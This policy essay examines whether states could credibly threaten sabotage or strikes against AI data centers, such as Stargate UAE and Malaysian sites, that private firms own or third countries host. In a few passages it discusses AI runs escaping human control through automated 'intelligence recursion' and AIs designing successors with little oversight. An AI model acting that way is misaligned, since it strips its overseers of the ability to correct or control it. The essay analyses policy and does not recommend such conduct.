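# Threatening force against AI computing that private firms own or third countries host

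## Why would a state threaten a data center at all?

A data center is a building or campus full of networked computers, and the largest ones train the most capable AI models. Several writers on AI policy have proposed that governments threaten these sites with sabotage or open attack to deter anyone from building an AI system that endangers everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, wrote in TIME magazine in 2023 that the members of an international moratorium should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more detailed scheme called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In both proposals, a government answers for the data centers on its territory. But private companies own much of the computing, and some of it is in countries that have no part in the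 rivalry, so it is unclear whose behavior such a threat would change.

### The target

The resource at stake is compute, or computing power, which in practice means specialized AI chips in data centers. Developers, the companies that build AI models, need it to train a model and to run it afterwards. During training, the chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, billions or more of them, until its outputs improve. A frontier training run takes weeks or months of this computation and produces one of the most capable models of its day.

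A frontier training run is hard to hide and hard to protect. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Wrecking the chips or cutting the power stops the computation but does not necessarily erase the work already done. David Abecassis (2025) notes in *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that a developer that detects interference with its training can resume from the last good version of the model.

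### What a rival might fear

One reason a state might threaten a data center is fear of how the owner would use the finished model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the prize of an AI race as a decisive strategic advantage, meaning AI powerful enough that whoever controls it can take control over others, for instance by overwhelming them militarily. They list preventive war among the race's dangers because a state that expects a rival to gain such an advantage, and cannot trust the rival's promise not to use it, has a motive to attack before the rival gains it. Milder versions of this worry are common in the AI industry. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, expect AI to reshape the balance of power among nations.

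The usual explanation of how a small lead in AI could become decisive is that AI would do AI research. Hendrycks calls this an "intelligence recursion". In a Lawfare podcast interview (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*), he gave the rough example of a company with about 200 researchers that suddenly has 100,000 world-class ones, working around the clock at a hundred times human speed. The weapons research that follows might produce a working missile defense or a way to find nuclear submarines in the ocean. Either would undermine a rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, on which nuclear peace has rested for decades.

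The other fear is that the owner loses control of the model. That could endanger the owner's allies as well as its enemies, whatever the owner intended. Hendrycks and Khoja write that even allies would have reason for grave concern if a state let AI systems design their successors with little human oversight.

Both fears are disputed. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted in 2025 that any country would pull far enough ahead, because China was then only about six months behind the United States and a country that fell behind might steal the leader's model. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney adds that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to disable every warhead of a nuclear power that keeps its launch systems off any network. But whether a government makes a threat depends less on whether the fear is correct than on whether the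 government holds it. Delaney estimates a chance of about 70 percent that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if only the United States had superintelligence.

### Deterrence, compellence and what a threat needs

The vocabulary of this debate comes largely from the Cold War. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state gets the behavior it wants through the expectation of more violence. Two kinds of threat work this way. Deterrence is meant to stop someone from starting something, as when a state warns that it will disable any data center where fully automated AI research begins. Compellence is meant to make someone stop or undo something already under way, as when the same state gives a rival one week to shut down a run that has been going since the spring. A rival that gives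 in to compellence has to switch machines off publicly, while giving in to deterrence can be almost invisible, because the rival never starts and need not admit that it had planned to.

Credibility is the degree to which a threat's target believes that the threatening state would carry it out. A threat of missile strikes has no credibility if everyone knows that the missiles cannot reach the site. Usually the target doubts the state's will more than its means, and in *Arms and Influence* Schelling wrote that the difficulty is keeping a threat of war from sounding like a bluff. The doubt grows with extended deterrence, in which a state promises to defend another state or assets abroad so that third parties leave them alone, as in the American effort to dissuade China from invading Taiwan. Schelling observed that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, yet he had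 heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France.

A textbook rule puts these pieces together. In the form that Wikipedia's *Deterrence theory* gives it, a threat deters when

p × C > q × B

where p is the probability that the threatening state carries out the threat, C the cost to the target if it does, q the probability that the target's forbidden project would succeed, and B the benefit of success. Credibility is p. The inequality also shows two routes to the same end. A state can raise C by threatening things the target values outside the project, which theorists call deterrence by punishment. Or it can lower q, by making the project likely to fail, which they call deterrence by denial. Sabotage of a training run is mainly denial. Since the believers in superintelligence take B to be close to control of the world, denial has to be very reliable to work, and Abecassis doubts that it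 would be: in his view sabotage would mostly delay a project, and a delay may not put off a state that thinks its survival depends on finishing.

The rule omits the other half of Schelling's account. "The victim has to know what is wanted", he wrote, and the pain has to depend on what the victim does. The party threatened must therefore be able to do what is demanded. Threatening a landlord over the conduct of a tenant he cannot evict only hurts the landlord. The threat must also come with an assurance, perhaps unspoken, that compliance will prevent the attack. A state that expects a missile strike whatever it does has no reason to stop the training run and some reason to finish it sooner.

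For AI, the assurance is the difficult part. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, objected that halting one's AI development is about as bad as being attacked, since the program is lost either way. Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection and reply that a threat can target especially risky methods, such as a recursion, and leave the rest of a country's AI alone. That reply works to the extent that the demand is narrow, because a developer that gives up automated research but keeps its chips, customers and ordinary models still has something to lose by defying the threat. If the demand is to stop all frontier development, the objection holds, and the threatening state has to offer something else. Hendrycks has mentioned sharing the benefits of a later, joint project, and Delaney thinks China might accept limits on its own AI in return for limits on American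 AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicts that any great power would act to stop a rival that was close to a monopoly on superintelligence, and says that the means of sabotage already exist. It recommends turning this into a stable arrangement by stating in advance what would provoke sabotage and what form it would take.

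The name MAIM echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the standoff in which each nuclear power deters attack by being able to destroy the attacker in retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja explain that MAIM relies instead on preemption, with a rival disrupting an AI project because it sees a danger coming. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

The authors arrange the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, from mild to severe, with a chance for the other side to back down at each step. The lowest step is covert sabotage, such as quietly degrading a training run. The next is open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them, followed by kinetic strikes, which are physical attacks with weapons such as missiles or drones. The highest step is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI. Abecassis points out that denial turns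 into punishment at this step.

A missile strike on a data center is close to the top of the escalation ladder, and the authors do not recommend it. In a passage that readers quoted under Hendrycks's release post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025), they write that some leaders may contemplate kinetic attacks if lesser measures falter, but that such attacks are "likely unnecessary". Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the Lawfare interview, because an attacker could disable the power plant instead. Nuclear powers have a further reason for caution with each other. Delaney notes that China seems to have no long-range missile it could fire at the United States that Washington would know carried a conventional warhead.

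The same wish to limit damage explains the advice to build data centers far from cities. Hendrycks compares it with "city avoidance" in nuclear planning, in which each side targets the other's bases and spares its population. If a data center shares its power plant with a city, even modest sabotage cuts power to homes and hospitals, and the victim is more likely to retaliate forcefully. The advice suits a government that decides where its data centers go, but it is less clear how a government should apply it when the site belongs to a foreign company or lies in another country.

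Critics have focused on what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks's main example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human in the loop. Wildeford and Delaney reply that progress toward that point is gradual, so a state could approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Abecassis argues that the reasoning is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win inspection rights, but a rival needs something like inspection to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can deter too, and that nobody has taken down the American power grid even though the United States has never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. The analogy is limited because everyone notices a blackout, while a company's research methods can go unnoticed.

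MAIM is also compellence more often than its name suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to put mounting pressure on a rival that is already racing, to show discomfort and a readiness to go further. Such pressure is a demand to stop something already under way. Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would fear disempowerment, a 60 percent chance that it would act on the fear, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. He multiplies these to get roughly a one-in-four chance that the dynamic slows AI by six months or more. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest how a fairly sympathetic reader rates the scheme.

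### Whose project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats states as the main actors. In the summary in his release post, Hendrycks warns of what happens if "one state inadvertently loses control of its AI", or if it succeeds in controlling it. The TIME op-ed that announced the paper, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes a scenario in which Beijing overtakes American labs and Washington threatens cyberattacks in reply, then considers the reverse case, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In an earlier interview reported by DatacenterDynamics, Schmidt pictured the most powerful computers of the future as state property, kept behind barbed wire on army bases in the United States and China.

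The paper acknowledges that this is not how things stand today and that corporations finance the projects, but it gives the point little weight, as do most of its critics. Abecassis takes the two parties to be the American and Chinese governments. Delaney also treats the United States as a single actor, though he admits that private companies make many of the key decisions. He expects Washington to take charge once the sabotage begins, which is plausible for an American company on American soil. But Abecassis raises the possibility that a government lets its companies press on because it fears that any interference would make it lose the race.

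Since the paper appeared, Hendrycks has told Frazier that he does not expect companies to halt voluntarily, because competition largely determines what they do, and that people who want restraint should press their governments. In a reply to critics six months later, he and Khoja observed that most frontier companies are planning for a recursion, and again drew conclusions about what states should do. Their position on private ownership is therefore fairly clear, though mostly implicit. They see the company as the source of danger and its government as the party to press. Neither the interview nor the reply discusses data centers in third countries. Blum (2026) reports in Fortune that Schmidt recently launched a company, Bolt Data & Energy, to develop power and data center campuses in West Texas, which would be privately owned but on US soil.

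### A target in war and a threat in peace

States can have reasons to attack a data center other than the model being trained there. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) describes strikes that Iran made during a war. According to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, Amazon's infrastructure in the region was processing targeting data for American military operations at the time. In such a case, the attacker wants to weaken or punish an enemy it is already fighting. It would do so whether or not anyone was training a frontier model in the building, so stopping a training run would not protect the building.

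A MAIM threat concerns only the training run. The two states are at peace, the chips may be doing no military work, and the target can in principle avert the attack by changing what it computes. The threatening state must be ready to start a conflict, whereas a state already at war only adds another target. Wildeford and Delaney think this is a large step under present norms, which treat training an AI as legitimate and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect those norms to change as governments grasp the stakes, and argue that a bid for dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war.

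Delaney suggests that if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish, and an attacker might then have both motives at once. Iran's nuclear program is closer to the peacetime case, because the attacker was worried about what the program might one day produce. But the Iranian state owned those facilities and they were in Iran, so it was clear which government could shut them down.

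A wartime strike on a commercial data center can show that drones get through, how much damage they do, and how owners, insurers and the host country's government behave afterwards. It is weak evidence that a state at peace would accept the consequences of firing first. It also cannot show whether a developer would have stopped a training run to avoid being hit, because nobody asked the developer to stop.

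## Who owns, hosts and uses the computing behind frontier AI?

Several parties usually have some control over a large commercial data center or a stake in it, unlike Iran's nuclear facilities. The host state is the country where the building stands. A home state is the country where a company that owns, runs or rents the data center has its headquarters. The operator runs the building and can switch its machines off, and it may be a different firm from the developer whose model trains there. Another firm may own the land, a third may own the chips, and foreign investors may have paid for much of the data center.

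### Layers of control

Each of these parties can interfere with the computing in its own way.

| Layer | What its holder can do | What limits it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territory (the host state) | Order a shutdown, seize the site, admit inspectors | Has to find out what is running before it can give a precise order |
| Power supply | Cut the electricity | Stops every customer in the building, unless the site has its own generators |
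| Land and building | End the lease and evict the tenant | Takes months, and may breach a contract |
| Chips | Take them back or rent them to someone else | Moving them means dismantling the cluster |
| Operator | Switch machines off or lock out one customer | Often cannot see what the customer is computing |
| Developer | Stop one training run and keep the work | Can restart the run elsewhere, so others have to trust it |
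| Model weights | Run the trained model on other machines | Needs other machines |
| Capital | Refuse further money, press for new managers | Affects the next building more than the present one |
| Chip license (the exporting state) | Refuse or revoke permission to ship chips | Chips that have already arrived keep working |

Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are the only layer that can be sent over a network or carried out on a disk, so a copy kept elsewhere survives the loss of the data center.

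Most of the other ways to intervene are slow or imprecise. A host government can end one experiment by cutting the power, but that also stops other customers' work. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) points out that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators is enough to take a large cluster offline. Only the operator and the developer can stop a single job while the rest of the building keeps running, and usually only the developer knows for certain what the job is. The operator knows who rents the chips and how much electricity they draw, which is much weaker evidence of what the job is.

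Stopping is also expensive for whoever sells the computing. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled the finances of data centers in ten countries for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They estimate that a 100-megawatt facility with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. An operator would probably want a court or government order before locking out a customer who pays that much.

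Which government could give such an order depends on the layer. Brookings notes that even close US allies may have legal powers to make companies on their territory disclose data or change their operations, and may use those powers in ways that do not suit the United States. The United States can instead restrict exports of the best AI chips, because American companies design them. It has been more hesitant to restrict chips that are already running. Mondaq reports that its 2026 guidance on chips for China-linked companies allowed bona fide data center operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

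Some companies fill most of the roles themselves. Google designs AI chips, runs data centers and trains models in them, so at many of its sites it is the operator, the developer and the owner of the chips. By contrast, the largest known cluster that Anthropic uses, at New Carlisle in Indiana, belongs to Amazon.

### Stargate UAE

Emirati, American and Japanese companies and two governments have different roles in Stargate UAE, a computing cluster in Abu Dhabi. It is the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt campus that President Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled in May 2025. The electricity a site can draw, measured in gigawatts, is a rough guide to how many chips it can hold. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025. At that ratio, 1 gigawatt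 could power nearly half a million chips. Stargate UAE is to have 1 gigawatt and cost $30 billion, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The territory and the power are both Emirati, and the power comes from a mix of nuclear, solar and gas. Zanon (2026) writes in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the full campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now. A site that large depends for years on the host government's energy planning, and the government could slow it down without ordering anyone to switch off a machine.

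The builder is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. His Royal Group launched the company in 2018. *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*, in Middle East AI News, traces the later investors. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, acquired a stake in 2020 by merging two of its technology companies into G42. The American private equity firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft later added $1.5 billion. When Silver Lake announced its investment, Sheikh Tahnoun chaired G42's board, which included the head of Abu Dhabi's finance department and the chief executive of Mubadala. G42 holds the majority of Khazna (2025), a data center company in which Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX have smaller shares.

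Calling G42 a private firm is therefore somewhat misleading. It has private American shareholders, and its interests may differ from the government's on some contracts, but members of the ruling family could handle an official request to G42 almost entirely among themselves. G42 is also the most likely owner of the building, although the partners did not name the legal owner of the building or the chips when they launched the project.

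The foreign partners are more conventional companies. *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), published on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, describes a plan in which OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle operate the cluster, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco provides networking and security. Nvidia and Cisco could withhold deliveries, repairs or software updates, which would hurt a new site immediately and a finished one gradually. The role of the Japanese investor SoftBank in Abu Dhabi is less clear. It is OpenAI's and Oracle's partner in the Stargate joint venture, which builds data centers in the United States.

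G42 may rent the campus's computing only to American hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and approved cloud providers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). American officials also want to see who uses the chips that G42 keeps for itself. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told The National (2026) that the Emiratis had agreed to build a "common operating picture" that would show Washington whether anyone was gaining improper access to G42's own clusters.

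OpenAI was supposed to be both an operator and the main developer, which would have given it the most precise control. Its role became less certain in September 2026, when the Russian news agency Prime reported in *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026) that the company had paused its plan to lease a huge data center in the UAE. If OpenAI stays away, another developer will decide what runs on the machines and own the resulting weights, and a state that wanted to stop a particular run would have to deal with that developer instead.

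Investment between the two sides runs in both directions. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* explains that the agreement includes Emirati investment in Stargate's American sites. Gulf funds were also discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round for OpenAI, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. If Emirati investors joined, they might own part of their own tenant. They could refuse to fund OpenAI's next data center or press its managers, but a minority stake would not let them shut down the present one.

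The last layer is the American export license for chips. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to both G42 and Humain, a Saudi government-backed AI company. At the Abilene ratio of power to chips, 35,000 chips need roughly 70 megawatts, about a third of Stargate UAE's first stage. In July 2026 the department dropped the license requirement for the Emirati government and a list of companies. The list includes G42, its subsidiary Core42, Amazon and xAI, according to Freifeld (2026) in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*.

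For G42, the permission expires on April 6, 2027, unless G42 and Core42 have their headquarters in the United States by then or have applied again, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. G42 was already considering selling shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal story that the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan relayed in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). If G42 did move its headquarters, the builder's home state would change from the UAE to the United States even if the servers stayed where they are.

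None of Stargate UAE appears to be running. On October 26, 2026, *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (EconoTimes) reported that the first 200 megawatts were still due to operate before the end of the year. Three weeks later, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a press release on IT Business Net, described them as "supposed to be live this year", and Hancock wrote that Nvidia would supply its chips in future. A few halls may have been working by then without an announcement. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned. The other 4 gigawatts are further off, and the UAE may now spread them over several sites. Even if the first stage opens on time, it will be about as large as Abilene was a year earlier.

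### Where the computing is now

Most AI compute is in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the country had almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters as of May 2025, and that the European Union had less than 5 percent in 2025. These shares are based on location, so a cluster in Virginia counts as American whoever owns it.

These figures agree closely with those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, 2025), whose method is public. The paper compiles reports on about 500 clusters from 2019 onward and adds up their computing performance, so one huge site outweighs many small ones. About 75 percent of the total was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Companies' share rose from about 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025, with governments and universities holding most of the rest. But the paper estimates that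 it covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. If owners in some countries are more secretive than in others, and Chinese owners probably are, the national shares are off by an unknown amount. The private share is less sensitive to this, unless the missing clusters belong mainly to governments.

A few firms own much of the privately held computing. Google alone holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. This figure counts computing by owner, so one cannot add it to or subtract it from the national shares. They also observe that all the major publicly reported AI data centers in Europe combined seem to contain less computing power than New Carlisle, and that Italy, Australia and South Korea have no known major site.

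A state that threatened the largest AI clusters today would usually be threatening a company's property, in most cases in the United States. Hosting in a third country is still the exception, but it could grow quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that a typical large project took about 22 months to build in the UAE and 24 in the United States, though that estimate excludes delays from the war with Iran.

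### Training outside the home state

National shares of computing do not distinguish training from inference. Training a frontier model needs one very large cluster or several working closely together. Inference, the computation that answers users' queries, can run in many smaller places, and Brookings notes that it benefits from being near users because they get answers sooner. Training has no users waiting, so it can take place almost anywhere with enough chips and power.

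American companies already do a good deal of inference abroad, but the foreign sites that attract the most attention for frontier training are still mostly plans. In August 2026 Brookings was still qualifying its discussion of the Gulf's frontier data centers with "if realized", and no American developer has announced training a leading model in the Gulf. Much of the official case for the Abu Dhabi campus is about inference. The Department of Commerce stressed that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE, but distance to users matters for answering queries and hardly at all for training.

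Saudi Arabia's plans are at a similar stage. Hancock reports that in November 2025 Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain, which said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a program for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, starting in the last quarter of that year, with larger deployments from mid-2027. The initial 84 megawatts is less than the 100 megawatts that Phillips-Robins and colleagues already regard as too small for frontier training.

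American export rules kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but for a long time they did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, was an exception and trained its models in China.

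There is less reporting on individual sites. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. They loaded the data onto about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips, planning to train a model and take it home. The newspaper did not name their employer. It later reported that the Indonesian telecom company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data center in Jakarta, with the Shanghai company INF Tech as the customer. INF Tech is a small developer and not at the frontier, so the case is better evidence of how such a lease works than of where the strongest Chinese models are trained.

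These leases reverse the arrangement at Stargate UAE, because the developer comes from China, the United States' main rival. The host is still a third country, a local company owns the building, and the chips are American designs. If Washington used a missile to stop a dangerous Chinese training run in Malaysia, it would destroy the property of a Malaysian or other non-Chinese operator, and the developer might still have its weights in China. Washington could also put pressure on the chip supply. It tightened its rules on China-linked customers during 2026, so the reports from 2025 may overstate how much of this renting continues.

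There seems to be no public estimate of what share of frontier training takes place outside the developer's home country. The known cases suggest that the share is small. Most of these cases are Chinese, and the developers involved are somewhat behind the American leaders. For American developers, frontier training in the Gulf is still a plan, which depends on construction, chips and tenants' willingness to train there.

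The distinction between training and inference is also of limited use to a threatening state. Brookings counts inference for research as part of frontier development, along with training. The fleet of AI researchers in Hendrycks's red line would mostly run inference, because each is a finished model at work. A data center in Abu Dhabi that a company built to answer queries could run such a fleet on the same chips and would look much the same from the outside.

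## Whom does the threat address, and who could comply?

A threat to bomb a data center puts pressure on everyone with a stake in it, but the threatening state specifically wants a computation to stop. On Schelling's account, it can achieve this only through someone able to stop the computation. The four candidates are the developer, the company that operates or owns the site, the host state and the home state. To compare them, suppose the threatening state demands only that one training run end within a week and not restart. The comparison depends on whether each party could comply, how quickly it could do so, how much it would lose by complying, and how much it would lose in a strike.

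### Four possible addressees

The developer can comply fastest, because its engineers can save the model and end the job within minutes. A developer that stops loses time to its competitors and usually pays some rent on idle chips. But a strike may not hurt it much more than stopping would. If it rents the site, it loses the use of the machines, but other companies own the building and the chips. It probably keeps copies of the weights elsewhere, and most of its staff work in another country. The exceptions are developers that own the sites where they train, as Google often does, and tenants that have paid years of rent in advance.

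The owner has far more to lose. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE are a fifth of the planned gigawatt, so their share of the $30 billion budget is roughly $6 billion. Based on the Carnegie Endowment's model of this kind of data center, they would earn about $400 million a month. A pause would therefore have to last about 15 months to cost the owner as much as losing the site. If the tenant must keep paying during the pause, the owner loses almost nothing by pausing.

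The owner of a data center may have no way to stop a single computing job. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) relays a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese developer Alibaba in a data center in Johor, Malaysia, that belonged to a third company, YTL. In an arrangement like this, the landlord and the operator may not know what the customer is computing. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a proposal to change this by having operators keep records of computing use for governments and check developers' commitments. An operator with those duties could comply with a demand to stop a particular job, while the main choice for an operator without them is between dropping the customer entirely and doing nothing.

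A host state can close a site within hours by cutting the electricity. It has a strong reason to do so, because a strike would land on its territory and probably kill its residents. But other tenants would later wonder whether the government would shut them down too. Malaysia has a lot of investment at stake. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about US$30 billion. Investors in this business are easily frightened. That November, while Malaysia was waiting for new American chip rules, bankers said that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centers had stalled (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*).

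The home state's power is legal. International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and what its own citizens and companies do abroad. Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how far American jurisdiction over companies abroad reaches, using a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 48 percent of these projects by investment value, and 56 percent of those described as AI projects. Including computing on American soil, they estimate that about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity could fall under American jurisdiction. The estimate is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for chips, the data end in 2024, and the dataset names no operator for 36 percent of the value. They also point out that several governments can claim jurisdiction over the same site, and that a claim does not by itself give a government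 control.

A home government could probably issue an order to its own company within days. It would suffer the least of the four parties from the explosion, which would happen in another country. But if it believes the run could decide the balance of power, it has the most to lose by complying.

The developer and its home government are best able to end a run cleanly, but they are often not the ones that would lose a building or citizens. A threatening state could try to get around this by pressing the host country to act against the company.

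### Triadic coercion

The political scientists Pearlman and Atzili study this kind of pressure in *Triadic Coercion* (2018). Triadic coercion is the use of military threats or punishment against a host state to make it restrain a nonstate actor on its territory. They began the project after Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, because they could not see why Israel would bombard a weak state to make it stop a strong militia. Their book covers seventy years of Israeli practice against Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Lebanon and the Palestinian Authority, with shorter treatments of India and Turkey.

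Pearlman and Atzili find that the threat can only work if the host's regime has at least a minimum of strength, which they divide into cohesion and capacity. A weak host may want to comply and still fail. Cohesion means that leaders can agree that avoiding the coercer's attacks is in the national interest, and can act on this even when it is unpopular. Capacity means having the police, soldiers and officials to carry out the decision.

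Egypt is their clearest case because it was weak at first and strong later. In the early 1950s Palestinians crossed into Israel from Egyptian-controlled Gaza, and Israel retaliated against Egyptian state targets. Neither King Farouk nor the officers who overthrew him wanted the Palestinian raids, but neither controlled Gaza well enough to end them. After the Suez War of 1956, Gamal Abdel Nasser's regime was much stronger at home, and it effectively closed the border to attackers for about a decade. In *Israel's Next War with Hezbollah*, Atzili describes a similar change in Syria, where Israeli retaliation was futile in the 1960s but threats against the stable Assad regime worked in the 1970s.

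Lebanon in 2006 was a different kind of failure, because Israel's military leaders hardly considered whether the host could comply. The chief of staff, Dan Halutz, proposed cutting Lebanon's electricity and fuel in steps. When a minister asked whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, Halutz reportedly answered that this "is not my business". Pearlman and Atzili attribute such decisions to strategic culture, shared beliefs that made striking the host seem right whether or not it worked.

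In an interview with Stacie Goddard, Atzili listed three further conditions, which apply to deterrence in general. The coercer must be stronger than the host, at least locally. It must be resolved to act and be seen as resolved, and it must state its red lines clearly. Wildeford and Delaney find that AI development lacks clear red lines, among other things, so a threat against a training run could fail regardless of the host's strength.

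The evidence for the theory is good but narrow. Most of it concerns one coercer, and in Egypt, Nasser became stronger at the same time as he learned from the war how strong Israel was. A review in South Asian Voices tests the theory on two more cases and finds that it holds. In 2003 Bhutan expelled Indian insurgents after building up its army, and in the 1980s Pakistan's military ruler, Zia-ul-Haq, had enough control to rein in support for Sikh separatists. But India used diplomatic pressure on Bhutan rather than force, and the Pakistani case ended in a bargain in which both countries' intelligence services agreed to stop covert attacks. These cases are better evidence that a host needs strength to comply than that military threats make strong hosts comply.

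### From armed groups to invited companies

A government needs much less capacity to close a data center than to suppress a militia, because a data center has a fixed address, a grid connection and no fighters. Even the Lebanese government of 2006 could presumably have closed one.

A host government needs more capacity to know what to close than to close it. On November 12, 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips. According to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix and could not see which law would apply if a company bought chips for its own use. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that six days later he said operators should comply with new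 American chip rules. On November 24 the United States blacklisted Speedmatrix and six related companies. In response, the ministry had operators told not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services.

Malaysia's institutions are unlikely to have changed much in twelve days, so the government's willingness to act probably mattered more. However, the pressure was economic, with no threat of force. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) also describes the notice as advice, which does not establish that anyone switched off a machine.

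Companies differ most from armed groups in how willing host governments are to act against them. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments*, Pearlman and Atzili write that hosts' relations with armed groups ranged from patronage to hostility, and depended mainly on what helped the regime survive. Nasser had little to gain from raids that could draw him into a war he would lose. A government that has courted a data center, supplied its power and invested in it gains a great deal from keeping it. In Abu Dhabi the same family runs the state and controls the builder, so closing the campus would hurt the family's own investment. A strong regime can put the national interest first, but it may decide that keeping the data center serves that interest. Brookings adds that hosting can give a state leverage over the United States in a diplomatic dispute, and the state would lose that leverage if it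 shut the site down.

A host may also share the threatening state's fear of a loss of control, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect even allies will. Persuasive evidence of that risk might sway the host more than a missile threat would. But a training run that has not yet hurt anyone is harder to recognize as dangerous than a cross-border raid, and a host that profits from it can reasonably ask for proof.

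Another difference is that the company has a home state. Atzili told Goddard that Iran's support for armed groups in other countries falls outside the theory because a second government backs the groups, and suggested calling this "quadratic coercion". An American developer in the Gulf is in a similar position, since Washington can encourage it to continue and punish the host for interfering.

The threatening state might then do better to pressure the firm's home state. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) examines three attempts to coerce one party through another. Israel failed to make Lebanon restrain Hezbollah in the 1990s. Nazi Germany got Britain and France to coerce Czechoslovakia in 1938, and the Soviet Union got the United States to coerce Israel in 1973. In both successes, the intermediaries were great powers with leverage over a smaller state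 that depended on them. A home government has comparable leverage over its companies, but complying would mean sacrificing its own AI project, which is harder than sacrificing an ally's interests.

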